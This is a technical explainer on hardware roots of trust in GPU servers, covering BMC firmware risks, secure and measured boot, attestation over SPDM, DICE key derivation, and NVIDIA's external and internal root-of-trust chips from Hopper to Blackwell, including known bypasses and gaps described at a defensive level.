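# Roots of trust on GPU baseboards and accelerator modules in AI servers

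## What a root of trust does in a GPU server

A root of trust is the small piece of hardware and fixed code that a computer system must trust without checking, and from which all its other checks start. In AI servers, it mainly protects firmware, the low-level software that individual chips run beneath the operating system. An AI server contains many such chips besides its main processors, and an attacker who replaces the firmware on one of them may keep access to the machine without any operating system tool detecting it. NVIDIA, AMD and Google all put hardware into their AI servers that checks firmware as it starts. Much of that hardware can also report to a remote party which firmware a chip has loaded.

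### The computers inside the server

NVIDIA's DGX H100, a typical eight-GPU server, consists mainly of two trays. The motherboard tray resembles an ordinary server, and NVIDIA lists two Intel Xeon processors and 2 TB of system memory among its parts. The GPU tray carries eight H100 GPUs, the chips that do the training arithmetic, and four NVSwitches, which join the GPUs through NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. This tray is a version of the HGX baseboard, which NVIDIA also supplies to other server makers. Eight InfiniBand network cards link the server to the rest of the cluster, and two Ethernet cards serve storage and management. The newest machine in the line, NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8*, keeps this layout, with two Xeons, eight GPUs, four NVLink switches and eight cluster network ports.

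The motherboard tray also holds a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer that runs none of the customer's work. Operators use it to restart the server, monitor its temperature and reinstall its software remotely. The BMC has its own processor, operating system and network port, and it works while the main machine is off. The DGX H100 needs at least three of its six power supplies to boot; with fewer, only the BMC is available. The GPU tray has its own management computer, the HGX management controller (HMC), which operators reach through the BMC.

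Nearly every component in a GPU server runs rewritable firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists separate firmware versions for the BMC, the BIOS that starts the Xeons, the power supplies, the Ethernet adapters, the solid-state drives and the PCIe switches that route data between chips. It also lists versions for the GPUs, the NVSwitches, the HMC and several supporting chips on the GPU tray. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, operators can install these updates over the network through the BMC, with a user name and password, or by typing commands in the server's operating system. An intruder who takes over either route can also try to install firmware.

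Reinstalling the operating system does not undo the damage, because the installer rewrites the disks but not the firmware. Firmware is stored in non-volatile memory on the boards and in the devices. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that this memory keeps its contents without power. When the server next starts, the malicious firmware starts first. *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, an advisory from the firmware security company Binarly, reports that on this widely used make of server, a malicious BMC image survives restarts of the BMC and also gives the attacker access to the main operating system.

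BMCs are an especially attractive target. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, calls their firmware "highly privileged", and CISA (2023), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, warned that operators often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and network separation for them. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, presented a scan that found more than 86,000 BMCs with management services open to the public internet. Of these, 54% had at least one critical vulnerability. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reports that a second scan, of 126,761 BMCs inside corporate networks, found critical flaws in nearly 29%. One group of newly disclosed flaws affects NVIDIA systems derived from OpenBMC, an open-source BMC operating system. These figures cover all kinds of servers, and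 AI clusters may well be better maintained than average.

For an AI developer, the most valuable thing in the server is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. During training, the working copy sits in GPU memory. A DGX H100 has 640 GB of GPU memory, and NVIDIA gives a figure of 2.3 TB for the eight-GPU Rubin board. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB and fits in one server, while larger models are spread over many. Pieces of the weights also pass through the NVSwitches and network cards, and saved copies pass through system memory and often the local drives. Firmware runs on or beside all of these parts. Malicious GPU firmware could read GPU memory directly, a network card's firmware could copy the data passing through it, and a compromised BMC could give an attacker access to the host operating system, which handles the saved copies.

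### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

The defences use two cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. A digital signature, made with a private key, lets anyone with the matching public key confirm who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since.

Secure boot uses signatures and hashes to decide whether firmware may start. The manufacturer signs each release. The chip first runs code in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture, and this code checks the signature on the first piece of rewritable firmware. If the signature is valid, that piece runs and checks the next, and so on. The ROM code needs a public key that an attacker cannot replace. Gupta (2025), in *The evolving landscape of secure boot and device attestation*, describes one option, in which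 the factory burns a hash of the key into fuses, tiny elements on the chip that can be changed only once. The key can then be stored with the firmware, since the ROM code can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the fuses.

Measured boot records what the chip loads without blocking any of it. Each boot stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip keeps the hashes, called measurements. Measurements may also cover settings, such as whether a debugging port is open. In attestation, the chip signs its measurements and sends them to a remote verifier, which compares them with the values it expects. Secure boot applies the manufacturer's rules on the chip itself, whereas attestation lets whoever runs the verifier decide which firmware to accept. An operator can therefore refuse to load a model onto a server whose firmware the manufacturer would still accept.

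An invented example shows the exchange. Suppose that a network chip should be running release 7 of its firmware, and that the manufacturer has published the hash of release 7, `4f1c`, in a signed file of reference values. (Real hashes are far longer.)

1. At power-on the chip's ROM hashes the image it finds, gets `4f1c`, checks the manufacturer's signature, stores the hash and starts the firmware.
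2. Later the operator's verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, say `83a0`, and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip signs the pair (`83a0`, `4f1c`) with a private key that only it holds, and returns the pair, the signature and certificates for the key.
4. The verifier checks the certificates and the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it has just sent, and compares `4f1c` with the reference value. They match, and the chip passes.

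The nonce prevents replay attacks, in which an attacker records a valid answer, replaces the firmware and then sends the recorded answer again. The verifier rejects the recorded answer because it contains an old nonce.

Secure boot and attestation catch different things, as four states of the same chip make clear:

| State of the chip | Secure boot | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Release 7, unaltered | Starts it | Hash matches the reference value |
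| Altered image, hash `b29e`, no valid signature | Refuses to start it | If secure boot fails to stop the image, `b29e` matches no reference value |
| Release 5, old but validly signed | Starts it, unless the chip blocks old versions | Hash matches release 5, and the verifier can refuse it |
| Release 7, which an attacker has taken over while it runs | Started it correctly | Hash still matches |

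The last row shows the limit of both methods, which establish what a chip loaded, though a correct, signed image can still contain a bug. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) quotes an October 2026 Ars Technica report on one such bug, CVE-2026-97631. The flaw is in open-source code that most server makers use in their boot firmware, and it lets an attacker run code before the later defences of the boot process take effect.

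The checking code can also have flaws. In January 2025, the server maker Supermicro patched a flaw that let malicious images past its BMC's signature check. Binarly's researchers then bypassed the patch, and Ivanov (2025) reported a related flaw that also bypassed the BMC's root of trust. Binarly later found that Supermicro's fix for the related flaw was incomplete too. An attacker with physical access can also try glitching, described in Gupta's slides, which means briefly disturbing the chip's voltage or clock, or applying an electromagnetic pulse, during the check. To counter this, designers add detectors for each kind of disturbance.

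Servers mix chips from many manufacturers, so the exchange of nonces and measurements needs a common protocol. This is usually the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry association DMTF. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is version 1.4.0, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) makes the family of specifications an international standard. Products lag behind the specification. For example, the NVIDIA network devices documented in NVIDIA (2025) use SPDM 1.1. One SPDM command fetches a device's certificates and another fetches its signed measurements. A BMC often collects the responses over the board's wiring and passes them on. For NVIDIA's programmable network cards, the requester supplies a 32-byte nonce with the request (NVIDIA, *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*). Because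 the device signs its own response, a compromised BMC can withhold the response but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

The verifier depends heavily on the manufacturer. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, NVIDIA both vouches for the identity of its networking products and supplies their reference values. A successful attestation therefore shows that a genuine NVIDIA device loaded firmware that NVIDIA released, but it does not show how good that firmware is.

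### How a chip proves its identity

Step 3 of the example assumed a private key that only the chip holds. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* explains that the factory puts a random secret into the chip during production, typically in fuses, where only the earliest boot code can read it. The chip can derive a key pair from this secret, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key. Another certificate authenticates the key that signed the first, and the chain ends at a root certificate that the verifier already has. A counterfeit chip can copy the certificates, which are public, but it cannot sign a fresh nonce without the private key.

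A single fixed key has a weakness, though. If malicious firmware ever ran on the chip and could use the key, it could sign a false measurement. The Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE, reduces this danger by making keys depend on the firmware as well as on the chip. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the procedure. After a reset, the DICE code hashes the first code that will run after it. It combines this hash with the unique device secret (UDS) to give a new value, the compound device identifier (CDI):

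CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(first code))

H is a hash function, and HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key, here the UDS. Nobody can work backwards from the CDI to the UDS. The DICE code then shuts off access to the UDS until the next reset, erases any trace of it from memory, and starts the firmware, which receives only the CDI. The firmware derives its signing keys from the CDI, and later stages can derive a secret in the same way for the code that follows them.

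In the invented example, release 7 (hash `4f1c`) and the altered image (hash `b29e`) produce different CDIs and therefore different keys. Even if the altered image gets past secure boot, it never receives release 7's keys and cannot sign as release 7. Legitimate updates also change the CDI, so manufacturers need a way to certify the new keys. One solution is to keep a long-term identity key, derived from the UDS, that the chip uses early in the boot to certify the keys of whatever firmware it has just measured.

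DICE also covers debugging ports, through which an engineer or an attacker could read a chip's internals. While such a port is open, the chip must either block reads of the UDS or return an unrelated value, such as all zeros, so it cannot derive its normal keys. DICE does not stop an attacker from impersonating a device whose genuine firmware leaks its CDI. Some manufacturers also make the DICE code itself updatable. The CDI does not reflect these updates, so customers have to trust the manufacturer's update process.

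### Old firmware and stolen keys

Firmware still has a valid signature after someone finds a flaw in it. The attacker in the third row of the table can therefore use release 5, a genuine release with publicly known flaws, and secure boot accepts it. Anti-rollback prevents this with a security version number. Suppose that release 5 carries the number 3, and that release 7, which repairs a serious flaw, carries 4. Once release 7 is running properly, the chip burns a fuse that permanently raises its minimum to 4, and from then on it rejects release 5. The operator cannot go back either, even if release 7 turns out to crash. Until the fuse burns, the old release still loads, so attestation has to detect it. OpenPRoT is an open-source firmware project for roots of trust, and its specification *Attestation* has the verifier check the security version number against the verifier's own minimum.

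Someone who steals a signing key can sign a malicious image with any version number, so version checks don't stop the attack. The remedy is revocation, which withdraws trust from a key, a certificate or a particular image. The chip itself has to enforce the revocation of a firmware-signing key, and it usually cannot consult a server as it starts. The revocation therefore has to be in the chip already, as a blown fuse or a stored list, and the chip needs a second key to fall back on. UEFI Secure Boot, which PCs and servers apply to operating systems, keeps such a list of forbidden signatures and images. Revoking a device's identity certificate is easier, because the remote verifier does the checking and can look up a current list online.

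### Beside the chip or inside it

One root of trust rarely covers a whole server, because the components come from different manufacturers. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* gives the example of a hard disk controller, which may need a chain of trust separate from the host computer's. Designers can place each root of trust in one of two positions.

An external root of trust, which NVIDIA abbreviates as ERoT or eRoT, is a separate chip on the board that checks and reports another component's firmware. A board designer can use it to protect a component whose own maker built in little or no protection. According to *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations*, many customers add a separate device because the protection inside the processor is limited in scope. The design is vulnerable to physical tampering because the external chip checks the firmware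 image in a memory chip, and the protected component then loads it across the board. Someone with physical access could splice in a device that presents a clean image for the check and a different one for loading.

An internal root of trust (IRoT) is part of the chip it protects, so there are no exposed wires to tamper with between the check and the code it covers. But its first code is in ROM, so no update can repair a flaw in it. The owner has to live with the flaw or replace the processor, which in an AI server may be an expensive GPU.

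External roots of trust can work together with those built into chips, and NVIDIA's servers use both. In the DGX H100, the BMC and the BIOS each have an external root of trust on the motherboard tray. The GPU tray has more external roots of trust, alongside GPUs that contain their own.

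## External root-of-trust chips on NVIDIA's HGX baseboards

On boards for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, including the H100, each external root of trust (ERoT) is a CEC1736, a microcontroller from the chip company Microchip. An eight-GPU board has more than a dozen ERoTs, each assigned to one component.

The model number comes from the name of an ERoT update file, `H100_SXM5_EROT_cec1736-ecfw-0002.0178.0000-n00-installer`, given in a Dell *PowerEdge* support article on a server with H100 GPUs. The file's version number follows the same pattern as the versions NVIDIA lists for the ERoTs on the H100's GPU tray. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, also identifies the ERoT as a CEC chip. It gives the H100's chain of trust as "CEC EROT (if present)", followed by three processors inside the GPU, and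 describes the CEC chip as measuring and reporting firmware. The words "if present" imply that some H100 products have no external chip.

The two ERoTs on the motherboard tray may be a different model from those on the GPU tray. In NVIDIA's *Version 25.10.1*, a 2025 firmware release for the DGX H100 and H200, the motherboard tray ERoTs run version 04.0058 and the GPU tray ERoTs run 00.02.0192.

### How the chip guards another chip's firmware

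Microchip's *CEC173x Trust Shield Family* recommends these chips for processors and GPUs that boot from external flash memory. The data sheet, Microchip's *CEC173X-TFLX Real Time Platform Root of Trust Controller* (2024), describes a 32-bit ARM processor running at 96 MHz, with its own flash memory and cryptographic circuits. The larger package is 7 mm square and can guard two processors, each with two flash chips. The data sheet assumes that the chip runs Microchip's Soteria-G3 firmware. NVIDIA distributes ERoT firmware in its own update packages and may have changed some details, so the sequence below describes the chip as Microchip supplies it.

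1. The controller is the first device to power on, according to Microchip's *CEC173x Trust Shield and Secure Boot*. It holds the guarded processor in reset, a state in which the processor cannot run any code, and cuts it off from the flash memory that contains its firmware.
2. Code in the controller's ROM checks the signature on the controller's own firmware and starts it.
3. That firmware reads a configuration table and one or more hash tables from the guarded processor's flash, and checks their signatures. The hash tables contain the expected hash of each firmware image.
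4. The controller reads each image that needs checking from start to end, hashes it, and compares the result with the table.
5. If every image that the designer marked as critical matches, the controller releases the reset signal and the processor boots from its flash.

The controller hashes the images again while the processor loads them, which makes the wire-splicing attack on external roots of trust harder, though probably not impossible. Some early boot code runs directly from flash and out of order, so it cannot be hashed from start to end. The controller instead compares this code byte by byte with a copy in its own memory.

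Once the processor is running, the controller continues to monitor the serial bus (SPI) to the flash. A board designer can define up to 16 protected regions where the controller blocks reads, writes or erasures, and can forbid particular commands, such as erasing the whole chip. When the controller detects a violation, it can block the command, reset the flash chip or cut its power, or reset the guarded processor. With suitable settings, this prevents an attacker who has taken over a running BMC from surviving the next restart by writing malicious firmware to the protected flash. The protection depends on those settings, however, and Microchip lets the guarded processor itself switch from the boot settings to a second set for normal operation.

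Recovery depends on which backup images the designer has stored. One option is a golden image, which the controller copies over the main image if the main image fails its check. Another is a fallback image, which the processor looks for by itself if it has trouble with the main image. Both are optional. If no good image remains, the controller signals a fatal error on one of its pins and, if the designer has enabled this, accepts signed replacements over the board's management wiring. The ROM has a similar recovery mode for the controller's own firmware.

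The controller also answers SPDM requests for certificates and signed measurements. Its identity key comes from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences between chips. The controller rejects any signed table whose revision number it has revoked, but only if the designer has enabled anti-rollback in one-time-programmable memory.

### Which parts of an H100 server have one

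The best public evidence is a sample firmware inventory for a whole DGX H100 in NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions*. Each external root of trust (ERoT) has its own firmware, so it appears as a separate entry, such as `HGX_FW_ERoT_GPU_SXM_1`. The sample has 17 of these entries, two for the motherboard tray and 15 for the GPU tray.

| Tray | Components with an ERoT entry | Components without one |
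|---|---|---|
| Motherboard | BMC, BIOS | 2 PCIe switches, 2 PCIe retimers, 2 CPLDs, 6 power supplies |
| GPU | 8 GPUs, 4 NVSwitches, HMC, FPGA, PCIe switch | 8 PCIe retimers |

Retimers regenerate the electrical signals on PCIe links. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits can be reprogrammed. A CPLD is a smaller, simpler programmable chip that on many boards controls the order in which other parts receive power.

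A missing entry shows only that NVIDIA's software does not report an external root of trust (ERoT) for that part. The part may check its own firmware, or nothing may check it. For example, NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network cards have no ERoT entry, but NVIDIA's update tool shows secure boot enabled on them. BlueField cards, which are network cards with their own processors, have both an internal root of trust and an ERoT. According to NVIDIA, the internal one holds measurements for the card's main processors and network hardware, and the ERoT holds those for the card's own BMC.

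The retimers and the motherboard's PCIe switches come from other companies, Astera Labs and Broadcom, so their protection depends on what those companies built in. These parts are also on the data path, so they are more of a concern than a power supply. An ERoT protects a component by controlling its reset signal. If a CPLD also handles power or reset signals, malicious CPLD firmware might be able to interfere with that protection.

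### One firmware update, step by step

NVIDIA delivers firmware in package files, each covering many components. The file names for its GB200 racks end in `prod-signed.fwpkg`. The release notes for the later GB300 racks (NVIDIA, 2025) list a certificate and a public key alongside the main packages. They also list a CoRIM, a signed file of reference values, for most packages, but not for the one that updates the CPLDs in the rack's switch trays.

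NVIDIA (2025) gives the full procedure in its update guide for the DGX B200, the successor to the H100 machines. The operator uses a command-line tool, `nvfwupd`, or sends the same requests through Redfish, the standard web interface for managing servers.

1. The operator stops all work on the GPUs, because activity can prevent their firmware from updating, and compares the installed versions with those in the packages.
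2. The operator sends the motherboard package to the BMC. The BMC updates and restarts first, and the other parts of the tray follow, including the BIOS and the two ERoTs.
3. The operator sends the GPU-tray package, again through the BMC, and names the whole tray as the target. The GPUs, NVSwitches, FPGA and ERoTs update in parallel. Nobody can update a single GPU on its own.
4. The operator reads the status of the HMC's ERoT, waits until its "background copy" is complete, and restarts the server.
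5. The operator installs a second, newer GPU-tray package and restarts again. GPU firmware from before a certain version uses incompatible data structures, and a direct jump to the newest release can fail verification.
6. Once the server is running and reports the new versions, the operator starts a background copy for the BMC and another for the BIOS, with a command named `CommitImage`.
7. The operator unplugs every power supply and reconnects it, or does the same through a remotely controlled power unit.

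Network cards and drives then need separate tools. For the July 2026 release, NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* gives update times of 85 minutes for the motherboard tray if its parts update one after another, and just under 11 minutes for the GPU tray. Each motherboard ERoT takes 34 seconds.

#### Two copies of the firmware

The background copy makes sense if each component's flash has two slots. An update would write the new release to the inactive slot and the component would start from there, while the other slot kept the old release in case the new one failed. The background copy would then overwrite the old release so both slots matched. The order of steps 2 and 6 fits this explanation, since the operator sees the new BMC and BIOS firmware working before committing it. Microchip's design has a similar purpose. Its controller writes a new image to a staging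 area and keeps the old one in a restore area until the write has succeeded. On the DGX H100, NVIDIA enabled the ERoT background copy with release 23.09.20 of the BMC firmware.

Keeping an old release as a spare also creates a security risk. Until the background copy runs, one slot still holds firmware with the flaws that the update fixes, and a component that falls back to that slot will run it. Anti-rollback cannot prevent this at that stage, because a chip that had already raised its minimum version would reject its own spare. An operator who stops after step 5 may therefore leave vulnerable firmware in the BMC's flash, even though the server appears to be up to date. The update tool does not block old releases either, and NVIDIA provides a procedure for forcing a downgrade.

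NVIDIA issues separate recovery firmware for components that no longer start. The GB300 notes list recovery packages for the compute tray's HMC bundle and for the switch tray bundles that contain ERoT firmware. They also describe a fault, which NVIDIA has fixed, in which the HMC sometimes failed to switch a connection that gives the FPGA access to the SPI bus of its ERoT. The fault shows that the ERoTs rely on other chips on the board to route some of their signals.

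#### Why the power has to go off

According to NVIDIA, restarting the DGX H100's BMC is enough to activate new BMC firmware, and an ordinary power cycle of the server is enough for the BIOS and the GPU tray's main components, but ERoTs and CPLDs need an AC power cycle, in which the server loses all external power. ERoTs probably need this because they have to be running before the chips they guard, including the BMC, which works while the main machine is off. An ordinary restart leaves the ERoT powered, so it continues to run the code it loaded earlier.

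The rule still applies after the Hopper generation. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* repeats it, and Cisco requires a full power cycle for some CPLD and ERoT updates on its eight-GPU B300 server. If NVIDIA fixes a flaw in the ERoT's firmware, a cluster operator therefore has to cut power to every affected server before the fix takes effect. On the GB200 trays, the operator can cut standby power remotely with a Redfish command.

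#### When one protection blocks the update of another

The Dell article that names the CEC1736 describes a failed update. A customer ran the ERoT installer from Linux on a PowerEdge XE8640 server, and it stopped with an error. The system log contained the message "Direct PCI access is restricted", from a feature called kernel lockdown. The installer needed direct access to hardware. When the operating system starts under UEFI Secure Boot, lockdown denies this access even to an administrator's programs, because malware could use it to bypass the operating system's protections.

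Dell's solution is to turn off Secure Boot in the BIOS settings, update the ERoT, and turn Secure Boot on again. While Secure Boot is off, the server will start an operating system without checking its signature, and lockdown no longer restricts a malicious program with administrator rights. This period is short if the operator remembers to turn Secure Boot back on, but in a large cluster some operators will forget to do so on some machines.

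Updating through the BMC avoids the operating system and its lockdown, but the server may still need to be on. According to another of Dell's *PowerEdge* articles, when a server is off, the HGX H100 baseboard does not appear in the inventory of iDRAC, Dell's version of a BMC, so the update fails its inventory check. NVIDIA tells operators of GB200 trays to have the operating system fully running before they update the GPUs, even through the BMC.

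### Do Blackwell GPUs still have their own ERoT?

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, comes in two main server forms. The HGX B200 and B300 keep the eight-GPU baseboard. The GB200 and GB300 NVL72 are racks of 72 GPUs. Each compute tray in these racks has four GPUs and two NVIDIA Grace CPUs, and the NVSwitches are in separate trays.

The GPUs in the GB200 compute tray very probably no longer have ERoTs and rely instead on their internal roots of trust. NVIDIA's update guide for the rack (2025) includes a full firmware inventory in the same format as the one for the H100. It lists six ERoTs, for the BMC, the HMC, the two CPUs and the two FPGAs. All four GPUs appear with their own firmware but have no ERoT entries, whereas every GPU in the H100 inventory had one. The guide also shows a trial run of an update on another tray, with the same pattern for the GPU side. NVIDIA has not removed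 ERoTs from all its large chips, as it still lists one for each of two NVSwitches in an NVLink switch tray.

The sample inventory in the DGX B200 guide lists an ERoT for each of eight GPUs, but it is not evidence about the B200, because NVIDIA evidently reused the H100 sample and changed the model name to `DGXB200`. The entries match those in the H100 guide line for line, including the version numbers. The sample gives the GPU firmware as 96.00.61, while the B200 release in the same guide uses 97.00.88. The sample also includes a PCIe switch on the GPU tray, which is missing from the guide's list of B200 components.

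The remaining evidence on the B200 is indirect. The July 2026 release lists one ERoT version for the whole GPU tray, 01.04.0055, without naming the components that use it. The HMC must have an ERoT, because step 4 of the update reads its status. The version number is in the 01.04 series, which NVIDIA also uses on the GB200 and GB300 trays, whereas the H100's GPU tray uses the 00.02 series. This suggests that the B200 board shares its ERoT design with the GB200, and the GPUs in the two systems run closely related firmware. But the B200 board keeps the H100's general layout, and NVIDIA could have kept the GPUs' ERoTs too.

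| System | ERoTs that NVIDIA's documents confirm | ERoT for each GPU |
|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | BMC, BIOS, HMC, FPGA, GPUs, NVSwitches, GPU-tray PCIe switch | Yes |
| DGX B200 | BMC, BIOS, HMC | Unconfirmed, probably not |
| DGX B300 | BMC, BIOS | Unconfirmed |
| GB200 compute tray | BMC, HMC, 2 CPUs, 2 FPGAs | None listed |
| GB300 compute tray | ERoT firmware in both the BMC and HMC packages | Unconfirmed, probably not |

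The B300 entry comes from NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*. The judgement on the GB300 is based on its close resemblance to the GB200. The GB300's ERoTs run version 01.04.0031, and NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Previous Releases* lists the same version for the HMC's ERoT on the GB200 tray.

Whether a GPU has an external root-of-trust chip affects both recovery and attestation for its owner. An H100 on a baseboard has a second chip that can monitor the GPU's flash and report on its firmware independently of the GPU. If that chip's rewritable firmware has a flaw, NVIDIA can issue an update. A GB200 GPU has to do this work itself, and NVIDIA cannot update the ROM code from which it starts. However, the GB200 design gives an attacker one fewer chip to target.

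Anyone with administrator access to a B200 or B300 server can settle the open cases in a few minutes by running `nvfwupd show_version` without a package file. The command prints the machine's inventory, in which any GPU with an external root of trust should have an entry that begins with `HGX_FW_ERoT_GPU`.

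## The root of trust inside NVIDIA's GPUs

A recent NVIDIA data-centre GPU contains several small processors separate from its compute cores, and three of them matter for security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the GPU's internal root of trust and starts before the rest of the chip. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the GPU and manages its resources. SEC2, a secure processor, is used mainly in confidential computing mode, in which the GPU hides data in use from the machine's administrators. In that mode, it checks and decrypts commands and data from the CPU.

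NVIDIA has published few details about these processors, and most of their firmware is closed. Two of the most useful public accounts are *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a part of the Linux kernel documentation that helps developers understand an open-source NVIDIA driver, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study in which researchers at IBM and Ohio State University recorded the exchanges between NVIDIA's driver and an H100.

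### How a Hopper GPU starts

Some GPU firmware, including the VBIOS, is stored in flash memory on the board. The rest comes with NVIDIA's driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU, and the driver must transfer it to the GPU during start-up. A Hopper GPU starts up in the following sequence.

1. The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the CPU. It runs code from its ROM, which checks the signature on the FSP's own firmware.
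2. The driver loads and repeatedly reads a register until it shows that the FSP has finished its secure boot.
3. The driver takes two images from its own files and places them in ordinary system memory. One is the GSP's first mutable code (FMC), the first rewritable code that the GSP runs. The other is GSP-RM, the resource manager that the GSP runs in normal operation.
4. The driver sends the FSP a chain-of-trust message. The message contains the memory address of the FMC, its SHA-384 hash, a public key and a signature (both of the RSA-3K type), and the address of the GSP's boot settings.
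5. The FSP copies the FMC, verifies its signature and starts it.
6. The FMC sets aside GPU memory, copies GSP-RM into it, verifies it and starts the GSP on it.

On boards with an external root of trust (ERoT), the ERoT checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP's ROM checks it again. An NVIDIA engineer confirms both checks in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing*, and considers the ERoT more fundamental because it starts first. GPUs without an ERoT, probably including those in the GB200, have only the ROM's check.

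According to the same engineer, NVIDIA added an ERoT to a GPU that can already check itself because the ERoT controls the flash and its updates, and can report on the flash contents without involving the server's operating system. But the FMC and GSP-RM come from the driver's files rather than the flash, so the ERoT's report cannot cover them and only the GPU can measure them.

In step 5, the FSP copies the FMC out of system memory before it verifies the signature, so the version that it checks should be the version that runs. An attacker who has compromised the server's operating system can change system memory at any time. If the FSP checked the FMC there and copied it afterwards, the attacker could swap the image between the two operations.

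The public key in step 4 also needs to be checked, because an attacker could sign a malicious FMC with a new key and supply the matching public key. The kernel documentation describes only checking the signature against the supplied key and hash. The FSP presumably also compares the key, or a hash of it, with a value NVIDIA stored in the chip, as in the fuse scheme used for other secure boot designs.

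Loading firmware through the driver makes updates easier, since a new driver can include new GSP firmware without a rewrite of the flash. It also lets whoever controls the driver choose which signed release to send, including an old one with known flaws. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) list such rollback among the attacks that confidential computing mode should withstand. They also write that secure boot and the root of trust together ensure that a GPU runs only "authenticated and uncorrupted firmware", which is a claim only about where the firmware came from.

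### The longer route on Ampere

Ampere, the data-centre generation before Hopper, had no such single message. Its root of trust was the boot ROM of SEC2, which on Ampere is a Falcon, NVIDIA's older type of control processor. SEC2 ran a program called Booter in a highly privileged mode, which the hardware allows only after verifying the program's signature. Booter then authenticated GSP-RM and started it on the GSP in a less privileged mode, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*.

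On Ampere, the driver has to extract code from the VBIOS, use another privileged program to set up a write-protected region of memory, and manage SEC2 and the GSP while Booter runs. Turing and Ada GPUs also load Booter through SEC2, according to a kernel patch by John Hubbard of NVIDIA. The driver has much less to coordinate on Hopper, where it waits for the FSP, sends one message and receives one response.

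Both designs check signatures in hardware, so neither has to trust the driver. Hopper's advantage is probably that an attacker who controls the driver has fewer steps to reorder, interrupt or repeat. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes several smaller changes that came before Hopper's: the V100 authenticated its firmware, the T4 used encrypted firmware that was harder for attackers to study, and NVIDIA added the ERoT in Ampere servers.

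### How the GPU proves what it has loaded

Every H100 has its own 384-bit elliptic-curve identity key pair. According to Nertney, NVIDIA burns the private key into the GPU's fuses and destroys all other copies during manufacture. At each full reset, the GPU derives a separate attestation key to sign its attestation reports. It uses the identity key only to certify that attestation key.

Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU derives the attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of particular firmware. As in DICE, an altered FMC that got past the signature check should therefore produce a different attestation key. The attestation certificate also carries a firmware identifier, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a check that this identifier matches the one in the attestation report.

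The verifier is a program that can run in the customer's own virtual machine or as a remote service. It starts with a chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own local copy | Anchors the chain and signs itself |
| Model | NVIDIA driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA driver | Belongs to the authority that signs device identities |
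| Device identity | GPU | Identifies one particular GPU |
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key for checking the report |

The driver supplies a root certificate too, but the verifier replaces it with the local copy. Otherwise a compromised driver could supply a complete false chain with the attacker's own root. The verifier then checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.

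Next the verifier requests the report, with a fresh nonce. The GPU returns 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. Each record contains a hash of a measured component, such as firmware, a configuration or fuses.

The expected values come in two signed files, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, because NVIDIA releases the two separately. NVIDIA calls each file a reference integrity manifest (RIM). The verifier checks each file's certificates and signature, then compares the GPU's records with the values the files allow. It also checks that the files do not both define an active measurement at the same index, which would give one record two sets of expected values.

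NVIDIA's verifier produces a list of results, called claims, that cover the nonce, signatures, certificates and measurements. The claims also show whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging functions are enabled. If everything passes, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state, and CUDA programs, the ordinary software for NVIDIA GPUs, can then run in confidential mode.

Outdated firmware can pass verification. The verifier fetches the reference files for whatever versions the GPU reports, so an old VBIOS with a known flaw matches its own old file unless NVIDIA has withdrawn that file. Operators can reject old releases by checking both version numbers in the claims, but they would miss the problem if they looked only at the overall result.

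### The driver that the GPU does not measure

The GPU does not measure NVIDIA's kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs with the operating system's highest privileges, although the name "driver RIM" suggests that it does. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes compiling and loading a modified kernel module on a Hopper system. The developer expected attestation to fail, but the measurements still passed.

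The reply in the thread explains that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware the driver loads onto the GPU. The kernel driver runs on the CPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check it directly.

When confidential mode starts, the kernel driver and the GSP agree on a master secret over SPDM, and all the keys that protect traffic between the CPU and GPU derive from it. A malicious kernel driver could therefore leak those keys while the GPU continued to produce valid attestation reports. This is a serious gap for anyone who relies on GPU attestation alone.

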